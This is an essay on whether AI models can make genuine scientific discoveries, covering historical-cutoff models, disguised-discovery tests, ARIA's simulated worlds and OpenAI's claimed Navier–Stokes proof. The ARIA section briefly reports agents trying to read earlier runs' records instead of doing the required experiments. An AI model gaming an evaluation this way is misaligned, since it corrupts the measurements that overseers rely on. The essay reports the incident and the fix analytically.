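The simplest puzzle works roughly like this. Someone passes a parcel into a closed room, and someone inside passes it out again. With no other information, the natural guess is that one person is in the room. Now suppose that the room holds at most three people, and that they have a way of changing seats that moves somebody but never the person who receives the parcel. Doing it twice puts everyone back. The only solution is that there are exactly three people, and the two who don't receive the parcel swap places.

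Shi and colleagues tested fourteen models on 259 such puzzles, many of them much harder. On one set, three commercial models gave the default answer in 106 of 108 trials without the extra conditions, and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all models and runs, the default answer appeared only once in 13,300 answers to puzzles that ruled it out. In the hardest case, a random guess within the permitted size would have been right about six times in ten billion.

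This is good evidence that a language model isn't limited to the most natural continuation of its data. It is weaker evidence that a model can make Einstein's leap, because the researchers supplied the conditions and the form of the answer. In Zahavy's terms, that is like giving a physicist the equivalence principle and asking what follows. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the larger question is how a model could propose the conditions itself.

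Shalyt and colleagues see the same gap in AI's record in physics. They sort discoveries into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. They give AI examples for the first two groups but put a question mark in the third, where the human examples include calculus. They think AI lacks the ability to pose the right question or invent the right principle, which takes self-direction as well as originality. But they attribute the recent emphasis on prediction to human incentives, not to any law about AI. Developers have mostly built systems to predict things such as protein shapes or the weather, so the gap partly reflects what people have tried.

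### Acting on a theory that the data contradict

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue more broadly in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) that AI predicts from past data, whereas people form theories about what could be true and then act to produce the evidence. A person can therefore believe something that the existing data contradict and turn out to be right.

Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. Around 1900 most attempts had failed, and eminent scientists such as Lord Kelvin and Simon Newcomb doubted that a practical flying machine was possible. The Wright brothers believed it was, and they divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and control, solved them one at a time, and flew in 1903. Felin and Holweg argue that a language model trained on the writing of the time would have given the experts' view.

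A model that only counted opinions probably would have predicted that heavier-than-air flying machines would fail. But there was also evidence that they could work. Birds are heavier than air, and the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896. The Wright brothers began by asking the Smithsonian Institution for recommended reading on flight. When their gliders produced less lift than the published figures implied, they built a wind tunnel and measured small model wings. They judged what they read independently, but they relied heavily on data, including data that nobody had collected before.

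The Wrights' example is also easier to admire because they succeeded. Inventors of perpetual motion machines have believed in their theories just as firmly and been wrong. Believing against the evidence is useful only if you are right often enough to make up for the failures, or can find out that you are wrong without spending much time or money, as the Wrights could by testing a wing in an afternoon.

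Felin and Holweg's contrast still matters. Someone had to decide the experiments were worth doing when respected people said they weren't. A model trained to give the answer most people prefer will tend not to make that decision, and even a model that could make it would still need a wind tunnel to run them.

### What people inherit

Research on cultural learning suggests that people depend on inherited knowledge much more than comparisons between AI and human discovery often imply. These comparisons tend to contrast a machine trained on vast amounts of text with a genius who seems to have started from nothing. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter cassava, a root that can release cyanide. Some Amazonian communities remove the poison by scraping, grating, washing and waiting for days. Poisoning can build up slowly over years,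 so no individual could easily discover why each step matters, and people follow the steps because others before them did.

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) studied such progress experimentally in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*. Participants moved weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. Each saw the previous person's last settings. Over chains of five people, the wheels got faster, but the participants' understanding of why did not improve. At least in this experiment, people made progress without the kind of theory that Felin and Holweg consider essential.

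Even famous discoveries depend on earlier work. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton described a study of 264 discoveries that several people had made independently, 179 of them by two people. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Two people are much more likely to reach the same idea at almost the same time if earlier work has brought it within reach than if it takes a leap that owes little to existing knowledge.

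General relativity fits Merton's pattern of simultaneous discovery less well. The mathematician David Hilbert was racing Einstein to the final equations in 1915, but he was building on Einstein's physical ideas. Nobody else seems to have been close to those ideas in 1907. Merton's simultaneous discoverers also all had human brains, so his cases don't show that inherited knowledge would have been enough for a different kind of thinker.

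The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960) that creative thinking works by trial and selection, as evolution does, except that most of the trials happen in the mind. By "blind" he meant that thinkers don't know in advance which idea will succeed, not that every idea is equally likely to occur to them. On this account, a discovery looks like a leap because other people see only the idea that survived.

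There are far too many possible theories for anyone to search blindly, and Einstein tried only a few. Campbell's answer to this objection was that thinkers use shortcuts learned from earlier trials. On this view, a scientist's education and a model's pretraining both make some guesses more likely than others before the search begins. The account is hard to test, but it replaces a mysterious ability with two things developers can try to improve, the quality of the guesses and the way of selecting among them.

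Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik (2023) accept that passing on inherited knowledge is essential to human intelligence, but they don't think it is enough. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, they compare language models to writing and libraries, which help people learn from one another. But they argue that innovation requires an effort to find out what the world is like and to act on it in new ways.

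Researchers asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot, which has a round base to trace. Adults and children aged three to seven usually chose the teapot. The models did worse, some much worse. Those models are long out of date, and the test would reveal little about a current model, which might have been trained on the paper. But regardless of this test, a model can learn which objects people mention together without learning what the objects can do.

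People still differ from current systems. They learn from far less data. A young teenager has heard perhaps a hundred million words, while developers train language models on trillions. People also keep what they learn as they work, as Einstein did between 1907 and 1915, whereas a model's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed after training, even if it takes notes. And people can choose a problem that nobody assigned and work on it for eight years. These differences matter, but they look more like differences in learning and self-direction than evidence of a kind of inference that no machine could perform.

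### How many falsehoods does a discovery cost?

Newton, who discovered the law of gravity, also spent years on alchemy and searching for hidden prophecies in the Bible. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) use his example in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* to introduce a general problem. A discovery is a true statement that isn't in the training data, but most statements outside that data are false. A model that goes beyond its training data therefore risks producing falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations when a language model presents them as fact.

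The theory begins with an estimate I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that the next bird will be of a species new to her is then about 20 in 100. If she had seen every species many times, she would have little reason to expect a new one.

Uzunoglu and colleagues apply this to facts. They call a fact that occurs once in the training data a monofact, and write *μ* for the number of monofacts divided by the number of training documents, where each document contains one fact. When *μ* is high, many truths are probably missing from the data. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had used the same quantity in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) to show that a model whose probabilities match the world must produce falsehoods at a rate of roughly *μ* or more.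 But they assumed that every unseen statement was equally likely to be true, which leaves almost no chance of discovery.

Scientists don't treat all unseen statements alike. A chemist who knows many compounds can tell that some untested formulas are reasonable and others absurd. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a frontier of candidate truths. Given the training data, each candidate has a probability of being true that lies between *α* and *β*, while nearly everything beyond the frontier is false. If *γ* is the average probability that the model's frontier guesses are true, then:

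expected discoveries / expected falsehoods = *γ* / (1 − *γ*)

If a fifth of the frontier guesses are true, the model should produce four falsehoods for every discovery. If half are true, it should produce one, and if only one in a hundred is true, 99. A model can produce fewer falsehoods per discovery by guessing only what is already almost certain, but then its discoveries will be small.

The ratio of falsehoods to discoveries gets worse if some guesses miss the frontier. Suppose a model makes 100 new statements and half of them land in the region where practically everything is false. If one in five of the other 50 is true, they contain ten discoveries and 40 falsehoods. The model has then produced about 90 falsehoods, or about nine for each discovery.

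Uzunoglu and colleagues also derive limits on the probability that a model's next statement is a discovery. Apart from small terms for limited data, the probability is at most *β*(*μ* + *ε*) and at least *α*(1 − *ρ*)(*μ* − *ε*). Here *ε* measures how badly the model's probabilities match the world, and *ρ* is the share of its unseen statements that miss the frontier. Suppose *μ* is 0.3, every candidate has a one-in-five chance of being true (*α* = *β* = 0.2), half the unseen statements miss the frontier (*ρ* = 0.5) and *ε* is zero. The probability of a discovery is then between 3% and 6%.

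They tested the main prediction, that more monofacts lead to more discoveries, on two small open models. In the materials test, a model received a set of chemical elements, the desired properties of a material and a description of its crystal structure with the composition removed. It had to give the exact formula. The training materials came from a November 2024 version of a database, and the test formulas first appeared in the database by September 2025, after both models' training data ended. For this test, a monofact was a combination of elements that occurred only once. The researchers built training sets of 10,000 examples in which the share of monofacts ranged from none to all.

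In the genomics test, the models had to find a single change to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would produce a given level of activity in three types of human cell. The researchers held back some examples at random because all the data were newer than the models. Here a training sequence counted as a monofact if no other training sequence overlapped it by more than 150 letters.

In both fields, the models recovered more of the hidden answers as the share of monofacts rose, whether they had one attempt or sixteen. More reasoning raised the scores but didn't remove the trend. The trend also persisted when the researchers held the number of element combinations fixed and changed only how many occurred once, so variety alone doesn't explain it. When the researchers tested one model on unseen materials from the older version of the database, falsehoods rose along with discoveries, as the theory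 predicts.

The trend disappeared when the models trained on the same examples three or five times, apparently because their probabilities became less accurate. Training on DNA alone didn't help with materials, though rare DNA examples helped somewhat when the model also trained on materials. So rare examples don't seem to give a model a general ability to make discoveries.

Other people had already recorded these "discoveries", so they were easy to check, but they were far more modest than a new theory of gravity. The models were also given the elements to use and the properties to aim for. Still, the experiments suggest that discovery needs different data from the kind that let a majority vote beat amateur chess players, because here the models benefited from examples that appeared only once.

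The exchange rate is less discouraging than it may seem, because it counts guesses before anyone checks them and would also apply to a person who guessed from the same evidence. If a proof checker can reject the four falsehoods, ruling them out takes only computing time, which is one reason AI's 2026 results on open problems are mostly in mathematics. In medicine, ruling out each one might require a clinical trial. The theory also fits mathematics imperfectly, because more reasoning can settle a mathematical guess without any new data.

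### A horizon that models cannot cross

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) claim a much stricter limit in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They say that a language model can't reliably perform a task that requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the model hasn't learned, or information from after the training data end. In their view, no increase in size or data can get a model past this horizon without a fundamental change in its design.

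They tested this with an electrical circuit in which diodes limit the voltage during a short circuit. They asked a GPT-5.2-class model to write programs to generate realistic measurements, once with only basic details and once with the full experimental procedure. They then compared the output with real measurements. Real voltage and current readings each contain their own noise, so they never satisfy Ohm's law exactly. The typical discrepancy was about 0.006 ohms in the experiment but around 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the generated data, because the program had calculated one reading from the other. Even with the full procedure, the generated voltages stayed in the range where the diodes hardly matter.

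This is a useful warning against treating invented data as evidence, but it doesn't establish the horizon, because the conditions that define the horizon are too strong or too vague. Ordinary image classifiers already succeed outside the convex hull of their training data. Kimuya and colleagues also allow the hull to be drawn in any "appropriate vector space", which leaves unclear what counts as outside it.

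The condition about causal reasoning, that a model will fail where it lacks the reasoning a task requires, is close to circular. It needs separate evidence of which reasoning a model lacks, and a single circuit can't provide that for all models. The condition about time is too broad. The training data contained enough clues for Uzunoglu and colleagues' models to identify some materials that were added to the database only after that data ended.

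Kimuya and colleagues suggest connecting a model to a physics simulator as one way past the horizon, but say the result would no longer be a pure language model. That definition is reasonable, but it limits the claim's relevance to AI, because developers already connect models to simulators, search engines and laboratory equipment. The part of the argument that still holds also applies to people, since a physicist who had never run the experiment couldn't write down its exact readings without measuring them.

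## What can a model work out from an earlier age's science?

Researchers can test whether a model could have made a famous discovery itself by training it only on texts written before a certain date and seeing whether it finds what scientists found next. This is now known as the Einstein test.

The best-known version comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity independently, as Einstein did in 1915 (cited in Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026).

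The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein described the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it in 1911 to argue that gravity bends light, so the model could have read the idea that Zahavy treats as the real leap. A pass would still be extraordinary, because the model would have to find the curved geometry and the final equations, which took Einstein four more years. But testing whether a model can make the leap itself requires training data that end before 1907.

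### Setting a fair exam

In a strict Einstein test, developers would hand over their system's design and training procedure before a panel of experts chose a past breakthrough, so that nobody could prepare for it. The panel would train the system only on what people knew at the time, then give it a problem that had puzzled scientists of the period. If the system asked for an experiment that people could have done then, the panel would supply the result. The system would pass if its theory was equivalent to the historical one or better.

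Such a test would measure originality and a good deal of independent judgement, because most of the training texts would support the theory the system had to overturn. It would measure self-direction less, because the panel would choose the problem, although the system could choose its own experiments.

The panel could easily reveal too much. If it asked the model to explain why moving clocks run slow, it would reveal one of the conclusions of special relativity. Even a short list of accurate facts can be a strong hint. A question about objects in a falling elevator, for instance, would direct the model to the fact on which Einstein built general relativity.

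Hindsight can also bias the marking. A model that makes thousands of attempts may state the right idea once by chance, and examiners who know modern physics will spot it immediately. A physicist in 1907 would not have known which of those theories to take seriously. A fair test therefore has to make the system commit to one answer.

### Models with old libraries

Michael Hla has tried something close to the Einstein test with GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters that he trained on about 22 billion tokens of old text. He trained it further on physics texts, then used reinforcement learning on experimental results that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. These included the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the radiation from hot objects that led Planck to propose that energy comes in packets. The model had to work out why its physics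 failed. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's description of one version, reports a score of 0.58 on his physics evaluation and recommends a later version that scored higher.

It would be an exaggeration to call this rediscovery, because Hla gave the model the odd results and trained it to treat them as odd, whereas a scientist of the time had to decide which odd results were worth worrying about.

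The model may also have read part of the answer. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, Hla built his physics reasoning models on a base model that had learned from physics texts up to 1905. Hla notes in his description of a sister model, *GPT-1905*, that texts up to that year cover Planck's early work. The model could therefore have read about energy packets before anyone asked it about hot objects. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* adds that the standard base model's training text included some material from after 1900. Hla has since trained a stricter line of models only on earlier text, with a filter for anachronisms in the physics.

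Levine and colleagues built a larger model, Talkie, which has 13 billion adjustable numbers. It learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They chose that date because American copyright on the texts has expired. The training text already covers general relativity, so they suggest testing Talkie on later work, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computation. They proposed these tests in April 2026 but reported no attempts.

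Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on the old text could write programs in Python, a language that dates from around 1990. Each model saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each new problem. In one case, an example program encoded a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the program that decodes it. It only had to change one plus sign to a minus sign, but it had to pick the right one. They think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. All the correct programs were single lines or small edits to the examples, and models trained on the web did far better. Still, the success rate of the models trained on old text rose slowly as they grew and trained for longer.

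The third model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) say leak-free models are crucial for the Einstein test, but they mainly tested TypewriterLM's general ability and whether later knowledge had leaked into it.

### Keeping the future out

Collections of old books often contain newer text, such as a modern editor's introduction or an entire volume catalogued under the wrong date. Levine and colleagues built a program to find documents with anachronistic phrases, and removed those documents. An earlier, smaller version of Talkie could still give facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, and the full-sized model can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Levine and colleagues also found that modern AI systems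 for transcribing scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts.

Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from their texts. They also tried to prevent leaks at the next stage, when developers teach a base model to answer questions. Each example answer for TypewriterLM could use only words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a few common words such as "the". According to Luo and colleagues, GPT-1900 learned to answer questions from examples that a modern language model had written freely. Talkie's developers took their example answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Anthropic's Claude to judge the model's replies. After this training, an early version answered in numbered lists like those on a modern website.

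To check for leaks, Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and measured how improbable each description was under the models, in bits per byte of text (a byte is about one character). This figure began to rise around the cutoff for the models trained on old text and stayed higher afterwards, while it stayed roughly flat for a modern model. Levine and colleagues had found a similar rise for Talkie with nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*.

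Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. Even with lenient marking, Talkie showed knowledge of only 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, and TypewriterLM of at most 0.6%.

These figures are less reassuring than they look, because even the best version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some correct details for only about 6% of the events *before* its cutoff. A model that recalls so little of the earlier period may also have been trained on text about later events without the test revealing it. With strict marking, Talkie recalled none of the later events, although its developers had already found that it knew about the United Nations.

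TypewriterLM's output included information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to multi-volume publications, for which the catalogue sometimes gave only the year the series began. A series that began before 1913 could therefore add volumes from decades later to the training data. The journal *Physical Review* began in 1893, so the same error could give a model access to most of twentieth-century physics.

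### Why failure would prove little

Luo and colleagues' results show that none of these models is a strong candidate for the Einstein test. The recall figures below are from strictly marked tests of versions trained to answer questions, and the science scores are for the base models.

| Model | Text ends | Adjustable numbers | Tokens of text | Earlier events recalled | Harder school science questions |
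|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 5.6% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 6.2% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 34.5% | 35.6% |

Most of the science questions offer four choices, so guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 51.6%. The historical models do poorly at school science, so we would learn little if they failed to discover relativity.

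Some of the gap comes from the modern wording of the tests. Luo and colleagues rewrote part of a common-sense test in old-fashioned prose, and TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of Talkie on modern web text with the same amount of computing power. The twin did better on average, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead on tests of knowledge.

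Much of the old text is also badly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same computing power, models trained on text from conventional scanning software achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple clean-up raised this to about 70%.

The models' training text is also missing books that Einstein used. Collections of scientific papers supplied only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text, though its books cover science too. TypewriterLM and Talkie learned almost entirely from English text. Einstein published in German, and much of the work on curved geometry was in German, French or Italian. A model limited to English would have to reinvent mathematics that Grossmann could look up.

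Larger models will make the test fairer. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far behind today's leading systems, and the supply of text from before 1911 is fixed. Developers might make up some of the difference by using reinforcement learning on mathematics, since a proof checker wouldn't teach the model any physics. For now, a clean success by one of these small models would be much stronger evidence than a failure.

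### Famous discoveries in disguise

It is cheaper to use an existing model and hide which discovery a problem comes from than to train a new model. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the field's technical terms, so that a model has to reconstruct the solution instead of reciting it. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests that such disguises are hard to get right.

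It tested whether a model could recognise a reinterpretation, in which scientists keep a theory's successful predictions but explain them differently. Hendrik Lorentz had explained the behaviour of light and moving bodies using an aether, an invisible substance filling space, which the experiments of the day could not detect. Einstein obtained the same formulas without it. The model received two rival accounts and had to pick the reinterpretation.

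Two more episodes came from history. In one, exploding stars looked fainter than expected, and the rival explanations were dark energy, which speeds up the expansion of the universe, and dust, which dims the light. In the other, the rival explanations were quasicrystals, whose atoms form an orderly pattern that never repeats, and ordinary crystals that had grown together in a misleading way. The researchers made up the remaining two episodes.

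The model made 12 attempts at each episode in each of three conditions, with the two accounts in random order. When the researchers left the names in, it was right 87% of the time. When they replaced every identifying name with an arbitrary label, it was right 48% of the time, which is about chance. Also removing the figures on how well each account fitted the data made little difference, and the model was right 53% of the time. The researchers conclude that on these episodes the model behaved as though it was recalling the answer rather than judging the theories.

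Relativity was the exception. The model got it right every time, even in disguise, because the researchers had changed the names but not the algebra. The theory contains the expression 1/√(1 − *v*²), where *v* is an object's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. It gives the factor by which a moving clock slows down, which is 1.25 at 60% of the speed of light, and it is recognisable whatever letters are used. Any puzzle based on a famous discovery faces this difficulty, because keeping the mathematics may give the discovery away, while changing the mathematics may change the problem.

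Excluding relativity, the model got about 17 of the 48 disguised trials right, somewhat worse than guessing. A failure to recall what it had read can't easily explain all of this, because its accuracy also fell from 83% with names to 25% without them on the two made-up episodes, which it presumably hadn't read about. The names probably carried meaning that helped it reason. Readers would likewise identify the murderer less often in a detective story if every name and object were replaced with a random letter, even if they had never read the story before.

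The experiment is also very small. It used one model with 20 billion adjustable numbers, released by OpenAI in 2025 and much weaker than today's leading systems. The 60 trials per condition were 12 attempts at each of five episodes, so they mostly show how consistent the model is on each episode, and the researchers don't claim that the result generalises beyond these five. The model also only had to pick the better of two theories, which falls far short of inventing one.

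Another experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* did require invention, on a tiny scale. The researchers hid a wave, sin 3*x*, in the part of some data that the existing description couldn't explain, and asked a model to propose the missing term. It suggested sin π*x*, sin 3.7*x* and similar waves, but never sin 3*x*. An automatic test could tell them apart, because the true term accounted for 97% of the hidden pattern, while even sin 2.9*x* accounted for only 68%. The model proposed the right kind of term with the wrong number, which ordinary curve-fitting software could probably have corrected.

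### Papers from after the cutoff

Researchers don't need to disguise science that is too recent for a model to have read. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turns 30 neuroscience papers into a kind of game. An agent learns a paper's topic, proposes a question, designs a study and receives the result. It can then repeat the study, explore another question or draw its conclusions. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its training data ended.

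Cui takes this as a sign that much of the models' apparent ability depends on familiar material, but acknowledges that companies don't fully disclose their training data and that missing facts might explain the drop. A neuroscientist who hadn't read any journals for a year would probably also do worse on the latest papers.

The game also penalises original ideas. Its software accepts a proposal only if it is close enough in meaning to a step in the real paper, so an agent with a better idea than the original scientists would get a hint to try something else. A low score may therefore mean only that the agent would have investigated the topic differently.

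Cui tested independent judgement by having the game sometimes return a plausible but false result, which an agent could catch by asking to repeat the study. When Cui showed the models such results on their own and asked whether they were valid, many did about as well as chance. Agents sometimes caught even fewer during the game. That is worrying in a system meant to overturn accepted theories, although even an expert can't always detect a plausible falsehood from one report. The models all date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

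### Worlds with different laws

Another way to rule out recall is to invent laws of nature and keep them secret. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, describes five simulated worlds in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). They cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world had about five rules unlike those on Earth, which an agent could investigate with three to six simulated instruments. The agent proposed several hypotheses, chose one to test, ran the experiment and repeated this for up to 24 hours.

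OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every relationship in the causal world, and GPT-5.5 missed one. In the other three worlds, neither found more than three of the five rules, and there were some rules that no model found. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

This is the best evidence here that language models can learn rules they haven't read about by doing experiments. ARIA set up the test partly in response to the claim that models can derive only simple variations on rules they have already seen, and the results count against that claim. But the scoring was generous. ARIA used each model's best run out of three in each world, so a model with a 30% chance of finding all the rules in a single run would have had about a 66% chance of a perfect score. It also didn't deduct points for wrong rules,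 so a model could pad its theory with guesses.

In early runs, some agents tried to read the records of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments. ARIA calls this smart behaviour in a badly specified environment, and a human researcher would probably read a predecessor's notebook too. But a test of discovery doesn't work if agents can look up earlier attempts, so ARIA now isolates each run.

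ARIA also tested how much extra tools help. Agents had to combine 40 imaginary compounds into the best possible material without running too many experiments. Letting them write their own programs, or keep notes on good strategies from one run to the next, helped surprisingly little. The programs were sometimes useful, but sometimes an agent spent most of its time debugging them.

ARIA worries that such worlds may happen to suit AI models if AI models help to build them. Even when people write all the rules, they can only use concepts that somebody already has, so nobody in 1907 could have programmed a world that ran on general relativity.

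## How much of AI's recent work on open problems is its own?

Open problems avoid much of this difficulty, because nobody has published the answers and nobody has to invent an artificial world. During 2026, AI systems began to solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. People still did a lot of the work. They posed the problems, developed earlier ideas, built the proof checkers, organised and paid for the computing, and chose which results to publish. The most famous and most disputed of these results concerns the motion of fluids.

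### Can a moving fluid break down?

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid with velocity *u*, and the right side gives its causes. Fluid moves away from high pressure *p*, viscosity *ν* drags neighbouring pieces towards the same speed, and *f* is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller.

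Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time, which they call blowup. A real fluid can't do this, so blowup would show that the equations had stopped describing the fluid. In 1934 the French mathematician Jean Leray proved that the equations have generalised solutions, but not that these stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

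The institute's official description allows four possible answers. In statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force on it always keeps flowing smoothly, either in endless space or in a pattern that repeats. In statements C and D, a smooth flow acted on by a smooth force can break down in the same two settings.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had proved C and D. In its solution, a smooth force stirs a fluid at rest into a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti. The core speeds up as it shrinks, but the total energy stays finite. A core that shrank to a tenth of its size in every direction would have a thousandth of its volume, so its energy would fall to a tenth even if its speed rose tenfold.

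*Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) points out that the result does not settle statements A and B. A fluid with no outside force acting on it may still always flow smoothly.

The problem remains hard even when an outside force *f* is allowed. It is easy to write down a velocity that becomes infinite and solve the equation for *f*, but *f* will normally become infinite too. The hard part is finding a flow in which the other terms grow without limit yet cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

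Two papers by the mathematicians Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren explain how the proof achieves this. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) constructs a collapsing vortex that needs the right force except for a leftover stress. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) cancels that stress by adding rapid pulses to the flow. A pulse that goes back and forth adds nothing to the average velocity, but the momentum it carries depends on the square of its velocity, which is never negative. For example, over a full cycle, sin *x* averages 0 while sin² *x* averages ½. Repeating these corrections leaves a smooth force.

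### What the agents did and what people did

OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had resolved two Millennium Prize Problems. It assigned groups of agents to all the open prize problems and to some problems it considered easier. Agents could exchange messages within their group, run programs and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, researchers suggested statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so the agents didn't have to guess which statements were true.

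One of the easier problems was blowup in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, with no outside force acting on the fluid, which surprised OpenAI's researchers. The researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, and later switched them to a newer version of the model. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on to other groups. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) quotes Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, comparing this to a bumblebee carrying pollen.

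A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify a version in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. On Navier–Stokes alone, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would take one person more than 700 years to read nonstop. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing cost $6–10 million, based on OpenAI's prices for its best public model.

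So the agents decided much of how they looked for a proof, but had no say in which problem to work on. According to OpenAI, the ideas that people passed around came from the agents' own work. Even so, a professor who chose a problem, divided up the team and circulated the most promising drafts would expect some credit for the result.

### The ideas the agents inherited

In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated an Euler fluid in a cylinder, with the top and bottom halves spinning in opposite directions, and found signs of blowup. Jiajie Chen and Hou later proved that blowup happens in such a cylinder, as *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) recounts. But the cylinder has a wall, which the Millennium problem doesn't allow.

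Luis Martínez-Zoroa took a different approach in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Diego Córdoba supervised in Madrid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how the two built solutions from an infinite series of layers that are each well behaved but blow up when combined. By 2023 they had proved blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force. But the combined force was not smooth enough. A smooth function can be differentiated any number of times, and they could be sure of differentiating this force only once. Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng later extended the method to a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity. The remaining step was to make the force smooth.

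Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story. The agents' use of pulses also resembles earlier work. By 2009, Camillo De Lellis and László Székelyhidi had used fast oscillations to correct errors in work on the Euler equations. Ten years later, Tristan Buckmaster and Vlad Vicol applied the idea to Navier–Stokes, though to much rougher flows.

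Buckmaster, at New York University, was also trying to take the remaining step. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, which they announced about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) reports that their papers also covered two related sets of equations and that they published Lean proofs alongside the papers.

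Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about his and Alpöge's method and used it. Scientific American quotes his claim that OpenAI's researchers finished the job with a single prompt, sent after information about the pair's work had reached the company. He also says that OpenAI offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a rival. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied using the pair's prompts or proof, and said the company's model had solved the Euler problem in a completely different way. But Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI's proof for Navier–Stokes does follow a method similar to the pair's.

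OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and acknowledges that the pair's result on the forced Euler problem came first. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. The published evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that the dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work.

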